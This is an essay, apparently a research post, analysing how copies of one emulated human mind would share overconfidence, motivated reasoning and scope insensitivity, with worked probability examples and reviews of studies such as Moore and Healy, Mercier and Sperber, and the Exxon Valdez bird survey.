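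The lasting part of personal bias would change much more slowly. If a person's biases correlate at 0.80 with that person's biases three years earlier, the biases of two copies that have lived apart for three years should correlate at about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. At the same steady rate, the correlation would take nearly five years to fall to 0.5. Many biases might last longer, since Stango and Zinman could not rule out perfect stability for more than half of those they tested. They also found little evidence that people with more settled finances, households or levels of well-being had more stable biases. Giving copies different lives may therefore separate their biases less than one would expect, although none of the participants' lives changed as much as an emulation's would.

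Even after decades apart, copies would probably still resemble each other about as much as adult identical twins do. The Australian twins were about 45 years old on average, and their errors about rank were still related. Copies would have been the same person until the scan, so they would start their separate lives with far more in common than twins do, and the common bias would remain however long they lived apart.

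The short-lived copies that Shulman and Hanson describe would not have time for much of this. By the four-day estimate, after a full day they would still have about 84 per cent of the temporary error they shared at the start, and practically all of their personal bias.

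## Overconfidence when every adviser is the same person

Given the stability results, copies of an overconfident person would probably all stay overconfident for years, in much the same way. The harm depends on the kind of overconfidence. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separate three kinds that researchers had often treated as one. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did. *Overplacement* is exaggerating how well you did compared with other people. *Overprecision* is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

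Overestimation and overplacement often reverse depending on how hard the task is. Moore and Healy gave 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes each, with ten questions per quiz. After the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores by 0.79 of a question on average but underrated themselves against others. After the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 and overrated themselves against others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that someone who has just taken a quiz has a rough idea of her own score and a worse idea of everyone else's, so she bases both guesses partly on what she expected beforehand, and relies on that expectation more when guessing about others. If she gets one question right on a surprisingly hard quiz, she may guess that she got two and that other people got three.

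A copy would know its fellow copies almost as well as it knows itself, so by this reasoning it should hardly overrate itself compared with them. It could still overrate the whole group compared with outsiders, and the other copies would probably agree with its estimate.

Overprecision is more of a problem because it appeared in Moore and Healy's data at every level of difficulty and affects how much weight an employer gives to any advice.

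### Measuring excessive certainty

To measure overprecision, researchers usually ask people many numerical questions, such as how long the Nile is, and have them answer each with a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the truth. A well-calibrated person's ranges contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. In the earlier studies that Moore and Healy cite, people's ranges contained it less than 50 per cent of the time.

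Moore and Healy's own experiment used a gentler method. Participants spread 100 per cent of probability over the eleven possible scores on a quiz, and the researchers found the range of scores that came closest to holding 90 per cent of it. These ranges held 90.5 per cent of the probability on average but contained the actual score only 73.1 per cent of the time. That figure rose from 55.1 per cent before people had seen the quiz to 85.6 per cent after they had taken it, so they were much better calibrated when they knew more.

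Professional forecasters are also too sure of their accuracy. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) describes an analysis of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions for the United States. The forecasters reported 53 per cent confidence in their forecasts but were right 23 per cent of the time.

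People seem to be overprecise even when they know their knowledge is limited. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) asked people about quantities such as commuting times and house prices, which vary from case to case and which most people know only roughly. A good answer has to allow for both the variation and the ignorance. Suppose commuting times in a city have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and you are unsure of the average by another 10. The variances add, so your answer should have a standard deviation of about 14 minutes. Soll and colleagues found that people's answers were about as spread out as the real quantities, with too little added for their own ignorance, which they were aware of but did not know how to include.

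People differ a lot in how much certainty they express. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, covers forty years of the same survey of economists. For most of that time, the most confident forecasters put the standard deviation of their forecast for next year's output growth below one percentage point, while the least confident often put it above two. Individuals tended to stay confident or unconfident from one survey to the next.

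Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), a companion post, found that at long horizons, forecasters who expressed less uncertainty about output growth did not make smaller errors. The most confident economists were therefore mostly more overprecise, so overprecision has a sizeable personal part as well as a common one. An employer who likes firm answers could easily copy someone with a lot of both kinds.

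### What averaging does to confidence

When advisers are different people, combining their conflicting forecasts corrects some of their overprecision. Suppose three economists forecast growth of 1, 2.5 and 4 per cent, each with a standard deviation of one point. An employer who gives their forecasts equal weight gets a combined forecast centred on 2.5. Its variance is the average of their stated variances, which is 1, plus the variance of the three central figures, which is 1.5. The combined standard deviation is therefore about 1.6, wider than any one economist's. If three copies of one economist all forecast 2.5 with a standard deviation of one point, the combined standard deviation is still 1, and the combined forecast is as overprecise as each copy's.

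On yes-or-no questions, averaging strangers' probability estimates can give a result that is too cautious. Suppose five people each know a different fact suggesting that a minister will resign. Each says 60 per cent, because each suspects there are other facts they don't know. The average is 60 per cent, but somebody who knew all five facts might say 90.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, correct for this by pushing the average, p, towards 0 or 1:

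corrected probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2.5, an average of 60 per cent becomes 73 per cent. Baron and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts of international events by nearly 2,000 people. The best value of a was 2.43 for the average forecast of people who rated themselves more expert on a question and 3.08 for the average forecast of the rest. For the less expert group, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts (Brier score) from 0.196 to 0.139. It would probably help less on new questions, since Baron and colleagues chose a to fit these. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an online forum post, raises a similar doubt about the freedom to choose a.

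This correction isn't justified when the copies all have the same information. If five copies know the same fact about the minister, their average reflects only that one fact, and each copy has already allowed for what it doesn't know. Baron and colleagues relate how far the average should be pushed to how much more the group knows than its individual members, and these copies together know no more than one of them does. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the best correction also depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

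Baron and colleagues' other reason for pushing averages away from 50 per cent could still apply slightly to copies. If the best possible judgement is 99 per cent, random error can raise someone's answer by only one point but can lower it by many, so it pulls the average towards 50 per cent. An operator whose copies gave slightly different answers might therefore need to push their average back out a little, or could avoid the problem by taking the median.

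Forecasts from overconfident copies usually need to be made less extreme. Baron and colleagues report that the best value of a was below 1 in some later cases, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when to make an average less extreme. If an adviser is right only 75 per cent of the time when she says 95 per cent, setting a to about 0.37 turns her 95 per cent into 75. An employer who instead used 2.5, which works well for strangers, would turn it into 99.9.

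### Agreement read as evidence

An employer can make the same mistake without any formula, just by being impressed that everyone agrees. Suppose yes and no seem equally likely answers to a question, and the overconfident adviser says she is 95 per cent sure of yes. If her 95 per cent were accurate, her report would multiply the odds in favour of yes by 19 (95 divided by 5). Since she is right 75 per cent of the time, it should multiply them by only 3 (75 divided by 25).

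Now three advisers with the same habits all say they are 95 per cent sure of yes. The odds from independent reports multiply, so an employer who treats the advisers as independent and believes their stated confidence reaches odds of 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1. The correct odds are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, if the advisers are independent. If they are copies that always agree, the second and third reports add nothing and the correct odds are 3 to 1.

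| How the employer counts the reports | Believing the stated 95% | Using the true 75% |
|---|---|---|
| As three independent reports | 6,859 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| As one report | 19 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

At odds of 6,859 to 1, the employer thinks the chance of being wrong is about one in 7,000. The right odds are 3 to 1, so the chance is actually one in four. More copies make the mistake worse. With ten, the same reasoning gives odds of about six trillion to one, though the right odds are still 3 to 1.

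Real copies would not always agree, because some of them would make slips. Suppose the adviser's way of thinking leads to the right answer 75 per cent of the time, and each copy independently has a 10 per cent chance of slipping and reporting the opposite. A single copy is then right 70 per cent of the time, or odds of 2.33 to 1. If three copies agree, the odds rise to 2.99 to 1, because they are very unlikely all to have slipped. Agreement between copies therefore helps only to rule out slips. However many of them agree, the odds can't exceed 3 to 1, because their shared way of thinking is right only 75 per cent of the time.

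People sensibly treat agreement among strangers as evidence, because strangers often have different information. An emulation would have learned this habit as a human, living among people who differed from one another. After ten copies agreed, it would probably feel about as confident as the original would have felt after ten different colleagues agreed, even if it knew they were copies.

### Correcting one mind once

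Copying also makes miscalibration easier to correct. An employer with a thousand copies needs only one track record, whereas a thousand different advisers would each need their own, and most people never build up a useful one. The operator gives some copies a long quiz with known answers, finds that they are right 75 per cent of the time when they say they are 95 per cent sure, and from then on reads every copy's 95 as 75. This works even if training does little to improve the copies' own calibration.

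If the copies answered 400 different questions with a stated confidence of 95 per cent, their measured hit rate would usually be within about four percentage points of the true one. The operator could then delete the copies that took the quiz and start fresh ones from the same saved state. The fresh copies would be exactly as overconfident as the tested ones, and they would not have learned to offset the correction by saying 99 per cent.

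This is a strong reply, and it may be enough for routine work. But reading 95 as 75 only moves the employer from the left column of the table to the right. Three agreeing copies will still seem to justify odds of 27 to 1 unless the employer also counts them as one adviser. The correction also doesn't make the copies more knowledgeable. Their agreement can justify only 75 per cent confidence, compared with 96 per cent for three independent strangers who agree after the same correction.

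The reply also assumes that one mind has one degree of overconfidence. *Individual Differences in Overconfidence* offers some support for this, reporting substantial evidence for a "core overconfidence" that is stable over short and long periods, although the correlations between separate measures tend to be modest. A person can be generally overconfident and still be much more overconfident about some questions than others.

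Moore and Healy's participants, for example, were much better calibrated after a quiz than before it. A correction based on their estimates from before the quiz would make them far too doubtful afterward.

Professional forecasters' calibration varies even more. For forecasts between one and two years ahead, Liberty Street Economics found that the forecasters' squared errors were two to four times the variance they had stated. If the errors follow a bell curve, their 90 per cent ranges would contain the truth only 59 to 76 per cent of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio fell below one, so the forecasters were a little underconfident. Suppose an operator tested copies of one such forecaster on two-year forecasts, found a ratio of four, and doubled every standard deviation the copies stated. Their short-term forecasts, already slightly too cautious, would become more than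 twice as uncertain as they should be.

The estimates have wide margins of error, especially at long horizons, and those for inflation are compatible with no overconfidence. They also depend on the statistical method used to turn survey answers into probabilities, and they average over many economists, whereas the operator needs to know about one. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a correction measured on one kind of question will work on another.

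The operator can respond by measuring a separate correction for each field, time horizon and level of difficulty. This would be a nuisance with a thousand different people but would take fairly little work with copies. It should work well wherever there are plenty of questions with known answers.

Even a well-chosen correction can be right only on average. For output growth more than five quarters ahead, Liberty Street Economics found no relationship between how uncertain forecasters said they were and how wrong they turned out to be. The result was similar for changes in the same forecaster's uncertainty over time, which is the comparison that matters most for copies. An economist might always state a standard deviation of one point, when it should be one in calm years and three in turbulent ones. Widening every forecast to two points would make the forecasts too cautious in calm years and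 leave them too confident in turbulent ones. To do better, the operator would need a way to tell the years apart that the economist didn't have.

### Questions without a track record

Some experts are already well calibrated. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and United States weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. They all get regular feedback on their judgements, which may explain their calibration, although people who are good at judging odds may also be more likely to take up such work. They also answer similar questions repeatedly, and an operator needs repeated answers of this kind to measure a correction.

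Confidence is hard to check against results when questions are rare and the stakes are high. Suppose an employer asks a thousand copies of a biologist whether a new laboratory procedure could start an epidemic, and they all say they are 99.9 per cent sure it is safe. To check that claim from results alone, the employer would need about 3,000 comparable judgements without a single failure. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, a run that long would happen by luck about 5 per cent of the time. Nobody has 3,000 comparable procedures, and a single failure might be a disaster.

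The employer could correct the copies' confidence using their record on questions with known answers. If the copies are right 99 per cent of the time when they say they are 99.9 per cent sure about ordinary laboratory work, the employer could treat their 99.9 per cent as 99 per cent for the new procedure too, which raises the estimated danger from 0.1 to 1 per cent. But the new procedure is probably harder to judge than ordinary work, and Moore and Healy's participants were most overprecise when they knew least. If the copies were right only 90 per cent of the time on questions like this one, the danger would be ten times the corrected estimate, and the employer would have no data with which to discover the error.

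Strangers have no track record on such questions either, and they share the overprecision that is common to people in general, but they may disagree. If two biologists are 99.9 per cent sure that something is safe and a third is 80 per cent sure, the average is about 93 per cent, and the estimated danger rises from one in a thousand to about one in fifteen. If the third biologist is wrong, the employer loses some time finding out why. When copies of one biologist are all 99.9 per cent sure, they may be right or they may all have overlooked the same danger, and asking more copies won't help the employer tell which.

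## Motivated reasoning when nobody is on the other side

The biologist's copies might also agree that the new procedure is safe because they all want it to be. If the original spent ten years developing it, every copy would remember those years and hope they had not been wasted. That hope can lead them, through motivated reasoning, to sincerely believe the procedure is safe.

### How a wish affects reasoning

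Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the case seems good enough. The wish affects which memories the person looks for and which rules they apply to the evidence. For example, a student who wants to succeed at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures, and may invent a theory about why people with her personality do well. She does not realise that she searched only part of her memory, or that she could have made a case for the opposite conclusion.

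Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought more carefully and were less prone to several biases, including overconfidence in one experiment. In some of these experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence.

A biologist who expects a sceptical colleague to read her report has a reason to look for its weak points first. If all her readers are copies of her, an argument that convinces her will probably convince them too.

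### Four cards

Psychologists often study reasoning with the Wason selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Subjects see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Subjects must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

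Many people choose E and 4, the cards that match the rule's wording. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Mercier and Sperber report in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that only about 10 per cent of people solve the task alone.

In a 2002 experiment, Dawson and colleagues gave some participants a reason to want the rule to be false. The rule now stated that all members of a certain group had a certain trait, which was either flattering or unflattering. Some participants belonged to the group. When the rule was unflattering and about their own group, more than 50 per cent chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in every other condition. Many people can evidently look for the card that would prove a rule wrong, but are much more likely to do so when they dislike the rule.

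### Wishes or earlier beliefs

A difficulty with such experiments is that people usually have reasons for their opinions as well as wishes. For example, someone insulted by a stereotype may also know plenty of people who don't fit it. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s thought people's earlier beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning.

A 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues has the same problem. They showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods but reached opposite conclusions. Participants rated the study that contradicted their view as much more poorly conducted.

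Even a reader with no preference about the answer might do something similar, though it looks like bias. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters crime. She thinks half of all studies on the question are sound and half are worthless, that sound studies are right 90 per cent of the time, and that worthless ones are right half the time. By the ordinary rules of probability, she should think a study that agrees with her is 62 per cent likely to be sound, and an otherwise identical study that disagrees is only 26 per cent likely to be sound.

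Someone who reads two studies that cancel out should be exactly as sure of her view as she was before. Mercier and Sperber credit Lord and colleagues with first demonstrating that people can become more extreme after reading evidence against their view. Simple updating doesn't explain this, although a more complicated version might.

Part of the dispute about motivated reasoning in politics is whether thinking harder makes the bias worse. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), cites studies in which the best reasoners or the best-informed people were the most biased, at least in some cases. SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a plan to replicate a 2023 study by Bago and colleagues that linked more elaborate reasoning to more motivated reasoning. The replication would reduce possible sampling biases in the original study, and a later stage would try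 to manipulate people's motives directly.

Copies of one person would start with the same prior beliefs and the same wishes, so they would tend to make the same errors whether those errors come mostly from beliefs or from wishes. The best remedy depends on the source. If the errors come mostly from prior beliefs, the operator can give some copies different evidence. If they come mostly from wishes, better evidence may help less because the copies will examine it unfairly.

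### Why disagreement helps

Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade one another and avoid being misled, and that psychologists have misunderstood its purpose.

People learn a lot from what others tell them, but some speakers are dishonest or mistaken. Listeners therefore check whether they trust the speaker and whether the claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust can still persuade them by giving reasons they can judge for themselves. It makes sense for the speaker to look for reasons on their own side, and to save effort by starting with a fairly weak argument and improving it only if somebody objects. The listener benefits from rejecting bad arguments and accepting good ones. We should therefore expect people to be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but careful and fairly objective when they judge other people's.

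If this is right, a group whose members disagree can reason better than any of them alone. Each member builds a case for one answer and the others look for its faults, so nobody has to examine every answer impartially. Mercier and Sperber add that the members must share an interest in finding the truth, since people who only want to win have little reason to give way to a good argument.

In an experiment by Moshman and Geil, about 80 per cent of groups solved the selection task, compared with the usual 10 per cent or so of people working alone. Other experimenters have found smaller improvements, with 50 or 63 per cent of groups succeeding. Transcripts suggest that most members changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong, rather than just copying whoever seemed cleverest.

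On a puzzle like this, a group may need only one member who sees the answer. If each of five strangers has a 10 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. Groups that succeed more often than that must sometimes put together an answer that none of their members had at the start, which Mercier and Sperber say often happens.

Copies could also do well at such puzzles. Suppose each copy has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing that the 7 matters, and the copies' noise is independent. The chance that at least one of a hundred copies notices is over 99 per cent. If that copy can explain the answer, and the others can recognise a good explanation, the whole group will get it right. This is much better than the majority votes described earlier, which always gave the wrong answer when most copies made the same mistake.

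But someone with the right answer does not always persuade the others. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi asked 115 Argentine students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically, first alone and then in groups of four or five. On average, the students judged 71 per cent of the arguments correctly alone and 78 per cent in groups. When only one member of a group had been right beforehand, the group was right 27 per cent of the time. Most of these failures involved the same invalid argument, which had a believable conclusion.

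Groups did no better than individuals on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Individuals were right about 51 per cent of the time and groups 44 per cent, though a difference that small may be due to chance. These arguments are the most likely to get past a group of copies, because every copy already accepts the conclusion and has little reason to check whether it follows.

In a second study, Massolo and Traversi used arguments about abortion with 111 students, 92 per cent of whom supported abortion rights. Groups still did better overall than individuals, at 77 per cent to 67 per cent. But this time a model in which the majority wins fitted the groups' answers better than one in which the member with the right answer wins. Copies with a strong shared opinion might behave like this too, and a single copy that noticed a mistake would then have trouble changing the group's answer.

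### What different motives cancel

Nearly everyone engages in some motivated reasoning, but people want different things, and the direction of their errors depends on what they want. A sales manager may underestimate how long a product will take to finish because she has promised it to a customer, while an engineer who dislikes the design may overestimate it. Averaging their estimates partly cancels these errors.

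Suppose everyone's estimate is wrong by ten weeks in whichever direction they prefer, and there are no other errors. If half of people want a high figure and half want a low one, the common bias is zero and the variance of personal bias is 100. The average estimate of a hundred randomly chosen strangers then has an expected squared error of 1. For a hundred copies of one person it is 100, because they all want the same figure.

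The advantage of strangers is smaller if most of them want the same thing. If 92 per cent want a low figure, the common bias is 8.4 weeks, which makes the expected squared error about 71 for a hundred strangers. It is still 100 for copies. A company that asks a hundred of its own managers whether it is well run may not get a much more accurate answer than it would from a hundred copies of one manager.

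Replacing copies with strangers removes only part of the problem of overconfidence, because much of it is common to nearly everyone. It can remove most of the problem of motivated reasoning when the strangers' wishes oppose one another. Motivated reasoning is therefore probably the bias for which using copies instead of strangers does the most harm, at least on questions where people want different answers. On a question nobody cares about, the copies may have no shared wish to bias them, so using them may do no extra harm.

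Copies are especially likely to care about questions that affect their whole clan, Hanson's word for all the copies of one original. Suppose an employer asks a copy to investigate whether others in its clan have been making expensive mistakes. In an economy as competitive as Hanson's, a damaging report could put every copy out of work, and perhaps end its chance to go on running. The investigating copy would therefore have a personal reason to find that the mistakes were isolated accidents, while a stranger, particularly one from a rival clan, might gain from exposing them.

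A copy that expected to be deleted that evening might still feel this way, because it would remember caring about the original's reputation. If employers also selected emulations for loyalty to their copies, as Shulman expects, the shared motive would be even stronger.

Copies will sometimes want different things. Two copies applying for the same job would each want to believe they deserved it more, and copies working for rival firms might argue over a contract. Some motives come from a person's situation, so an operator can change them without changing the person. But the copies would usually still share the wishes they inherited from the original, such as wanting to have been right about a theory or not to have wasted ten years.

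Trust might make matters worse. On Mercier and Sperber's account, people examine an argument most carefully when it conflicts with their beliefs or when they don't trust the speaker. Copies would often have good reason to trust one another, and their beliefs would rarely conflict, so their discussions would be friendly and efficient but might involve very little checking. Mercier expects that when people who already agree exchange arguments, they gather more arguments without examining them much, and the group may become more extreme. Each copy would hear new reasons for something it already believed and might reasonably feel that the case had become stronger.

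### When a biased search works

Confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for support for one's existing beliefs, can make a group's search more thorough. A simple model shows when this is likely.

Suppose five engineers are trying to find out whether a machine failed because of a bad valve or a software error. The valve looks more likely at first, but the real cause is the software, and one log file would prove it. An engineer trying to show that the software was at fault has a 50 per cent chance of finding the file. One trying to blame the valve has a 5 per cent chance, and one who divides the time fairly between the two has a 25 per cent chance. Assume that each engineer's chance of finding the file is independent of the others' and that anyone who finds it can convince the rest.

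| Group of five | Chance that somebody finds the file |
|---|---|
| All looking for proof against the valve | 23% |
| All dividing their time fairly | 76% |
| Three blaming the valve, two blaming the software | 79% |

With these invented numbers, the divided group does about as well as the fair-minded one, even though every member is biased. Five copies of an engineer who suspects the valve do much worse. Their bias barely reduces their skill, but all five apply that skill to the valve. Five copies of a fair-minded engineer would do as well as five fair-minded strangers.

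The philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor simulated networks of learners and found that moderate confirmation bias often improved the group's learning, while a stronger form could harm it. Some stubbornness can stop a group from abandoning a good idea after a few unlucky results, but only if somebody favours that idea in the first place. If every copy starts out favouring the wrong idea, stubbornness just delays the correction.

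*Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) compares choosing an action to looking for the highest point in a hilly landscape. Someone who reaches the top of a small hill tends to justify that spot instead of looking for a higher one. Strangers may start in different places and climb different hills, but fresh copies start in the same place, so they are likely to climb the same hill and agree that it was a good choice.

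### Are people good judges of other people's arguments?

Mercier and Sperber's theory depends on its most doubtful claim, that people are fairly objective when they judge arguments. *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a paper on how people judge fallacies, cites several studies in which people thought everyday arguments were better when they agreed with the claims. PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (2025) reports an experiment in which agreement with the rater's beliefs affected ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. A second experiment found the same pattern, whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

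Mercier proposes that people first evaluate an unwelcome argument fairly and then think of objections to it. In a conversation, the other person could answer those objections, but nobody answers them when a participant fills in a questionnaire alone. This would explain why discussion changes minds more often than leaflets do. The explanation is hard to test because a rating doesn't show when the bias arose. Mercier leaves open whether earlier beliefs distort the evaluation itself.

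Copies of one person are unlikely to be much help in checking one another's arguments. If people judge arguments by whether they agree with them, copies will approve of one another's because they share the conclusions. If people judge fairly but examine closely only the arguments they disagree with, copies will seldom examine one another's closely.

People also notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency known as the *bias blind spot*. When a salesman praises his own product, the customer can see that he has something to gain. The salesman sees only the product's good points and takes them to be the reasons for his opinion. Kunda's account helps explain the difference, because people do not observe their wishes affecting which evidence comes to mind.

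Strangers can limit the harm from the blind spot by pointing out each other's biases. Copies might be worse at this, even if they regarded each other as separate people. Suppose one copy of the biologist checks another's report for bias. The reader remembers the same ten years of work, finds the same evidence impressive and has the same hopes, so it will probably think the report is a fair summary of the facts.

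### Rejecting one's own argument

One experiment suggests that this may be too pessimistic. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people would criticise their own arguments if they thought somebody else had written them. Participants answered five logic problems online and explained each answer. They then saw each problem again, alongside their own answer and another participant's answer and explanation, and could change their answer.

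On one problem, the researchers told participants they had given an answer that they hadn't, and presented their real answer and explanation as another person's. At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. About half said they had. The others had often rejected what they themselves had written a few minutes earlier.

| Result | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
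|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument, among the rest | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

Participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, so they were not just being contrary. The second experiment also showed that writing the arguments had helped them little. They first gave quick answers, then wrote explanations and could change their answers. Most kept their answers, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. They became more discriminating only when they thought they were judging someone else's work.

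A person can evidently find faults in an argument that they missed while writing it, so a copy might find faults in another copy's report. This kind of review might even work better with copies, because a copy started from a state saved before the original saw the problem would not remember answering it, although it might recognise its own style.

### What hiding the author would leave

An operator might therefore remove the names from all reports before the copies review one another's work, but Trouche and colleagues' experiment does not show what hiding authorship alone would do. They changed the author's name and also told participants that they had given a different answer, so participants began by disagreeing with the argument's conclusion. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement matters a great deal, because in their view people examine an argument superficially whenever they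 agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it.

Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test in which experimenters gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments. If this holds more generally, hiding the author's name may do little on its own, and most of the criticism in Trouche and colleagues' experiment came from disagreement. Hiding the name may still be worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort and the copies might otherwise be gentler with their own clan.

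An operator could create disagreement by telling a fresh copy that it had previously reached the opposite conclusion. This would be dishonest, and it would work only until copies learned to expect it. If the original had heard of the practice before being scanned, every copy would be suspicious from the start.

Another problem is that Trouche and colleagues knew the right answers, and if a participant had been wrong, they credited that participant with the right one. Anyone who then rejected their own bad argument was left with a correct answer that the experimenters had supplied. Among those who did not notice the switch, the proportion of right answers rose from 41 to 62 per cent in the first experiment and from 43 to 64 per cent in the second. Some of them may have found the right answer more convincing when they saw it, without finding a flaw in their old argument. An operator who does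 not know whether the biologist's procedure is safe can't supply the right answer.

The participants also had little reason to care which answer was right, whereas the biologist's copies would care a lot. Suppose an operator hides the author of a report that calls the procedure safe and tells a fresh copy that it earlier judged the procedure dangerous. The copy may read the report more critically as a result, but the report would also be good news about ten years of work it remembers doing. If the report contains an obvious mistake, the copy will probably admit it, since Kunda found that people often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. The copy might be more likely to overlook a doubtful assumption, because it could find a respectable reason to accept it.

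The operator could instead start the reviewer from a state saved before those ten years. That copy would have much less reason to hope the procedure was safe, but it would have to learn how the procedure worked.

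## Scope insensitivity, a bias that diverse crowds share too

Strangers often want different things, so much of their motivated reasoning can cancel out in a mixed group. But scope insensitivity pushes most people the same way, towards giving too little to large problems compared with small ones.

Economists measure this with the *scope elasticity*, which is roughly the percentage by which people's payments rise when the amount of a good, such as clean water or saved lives, rises by 1 per cent. It is 1 if payments rise in proportion to the amount and 0 if the amount makes no difference.

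### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence comes from research prompted by the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon expected claims for damage to a coast that most Americans would never visit. The usual way to price such damage is *contingent valuation*, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon paid a team of economists to test the method, and Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992).

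In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers recruited at two malls in and around Atlanta filled in a questionnaire about waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. They read that nets over the ponds would prevent the deaths but make oil products more expensive, and wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, which differed only in the number of birds. The results below exclude protest answers and others that the economists judged invalid.

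| Birds saved each year | Answers | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

Over the whole range, the elasticity is about 0.02. The answers varied a lot within each group, so the true difference between the largest and smallest programmes could be more than $8. Given that variation, a difference of more than about $37 is unlikely, and even that would be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many birds. William Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test.

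The questionnaire may have made the three numbers look more alike than they were, because it also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route. A shopper who focused more on the percentage than on the total would have seen a small figure in any version. Each shopper saw only one version, so the study can't show how many people would have ignored the difference if they had seen all three.

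### Why the amount matters so little

One explanation is that people judge by a single pictured example. A shopper imagines one duck covered in oil, feels sorry for it, and turns that feeling into a dollar amount. The picture is much the same whether 2,000 ducks are dying or 200,000. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue more generally that dollar answers in such surveys express attitudes, not economic preferences. Someone can strongly favour saving birds without having a view on how many to save.

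Another explanation is that people pay for the satisfaction of giving, which economists call *warm glow*. A donor may feel about equally good after helping with a small problem or a large one. Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that what people pay for moral satisfaction does not measure the value of the good itself. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000), in *Contingent Valuation*, reply that economists don't normally ask why somebody wants something. They also describe a test of whether people offer money just to please an interviewer. Half of the respondents wrote their answers down and put them in a locked ballot box, which made no significant difference. This doesn't rule out warm glow, since a donor could still enjoy giving in private.

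The pattern could also be rational, because each extra unit of a good may be worth less than the one before. Somebody who would pay a lot for a first nature reserve might sensibly pay little for a tenth. This explanation fits the bird results poorly. On average, households would pay $80 to save the first 2,000 birds and only $8 more to save the next 198,000, so the value of a bird would have to fall about a thousandfold after the programme had saved 0.025 per cent of the population.

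### The survey economists' reply

Carson and colleagues blame poor surveys for such results. The shoppers took 10 to 12 minutes over the whole questionnaire, whereas in most such studies, they write, people spend 20 to 40 minutes just learning about the good. They cite Carson's review of studies since 1984 in which different groups valued different amounts. People offered more for the larger amount in 31 of these studies and did not in four. When the same person values several amounts, researchers almost always find some sensitivity to the amount. Critics answer that such people may only be trying to look consistent.

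Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) got a very different result in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*. Of the 111 studies they reviewed, 54 per cent failed. The failure rate rose from 49 per cent up to 2001 to 59 per cent afterwards, although survey methods had supposedly improved. A study can also pass with only a small increase in payments. In the 21 studies that allowed elasticities to be calculated, twelve elasticities were below 0.2 and only three were above 0.5.

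Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, objects that Burrows and colleagues left out every study in which the same person valued several amounts, and that they counted at least one study as a fail although its abstract reports a pass. He also sees no objective reason to call an elasticity of 0.2 or 0.5 adequate.

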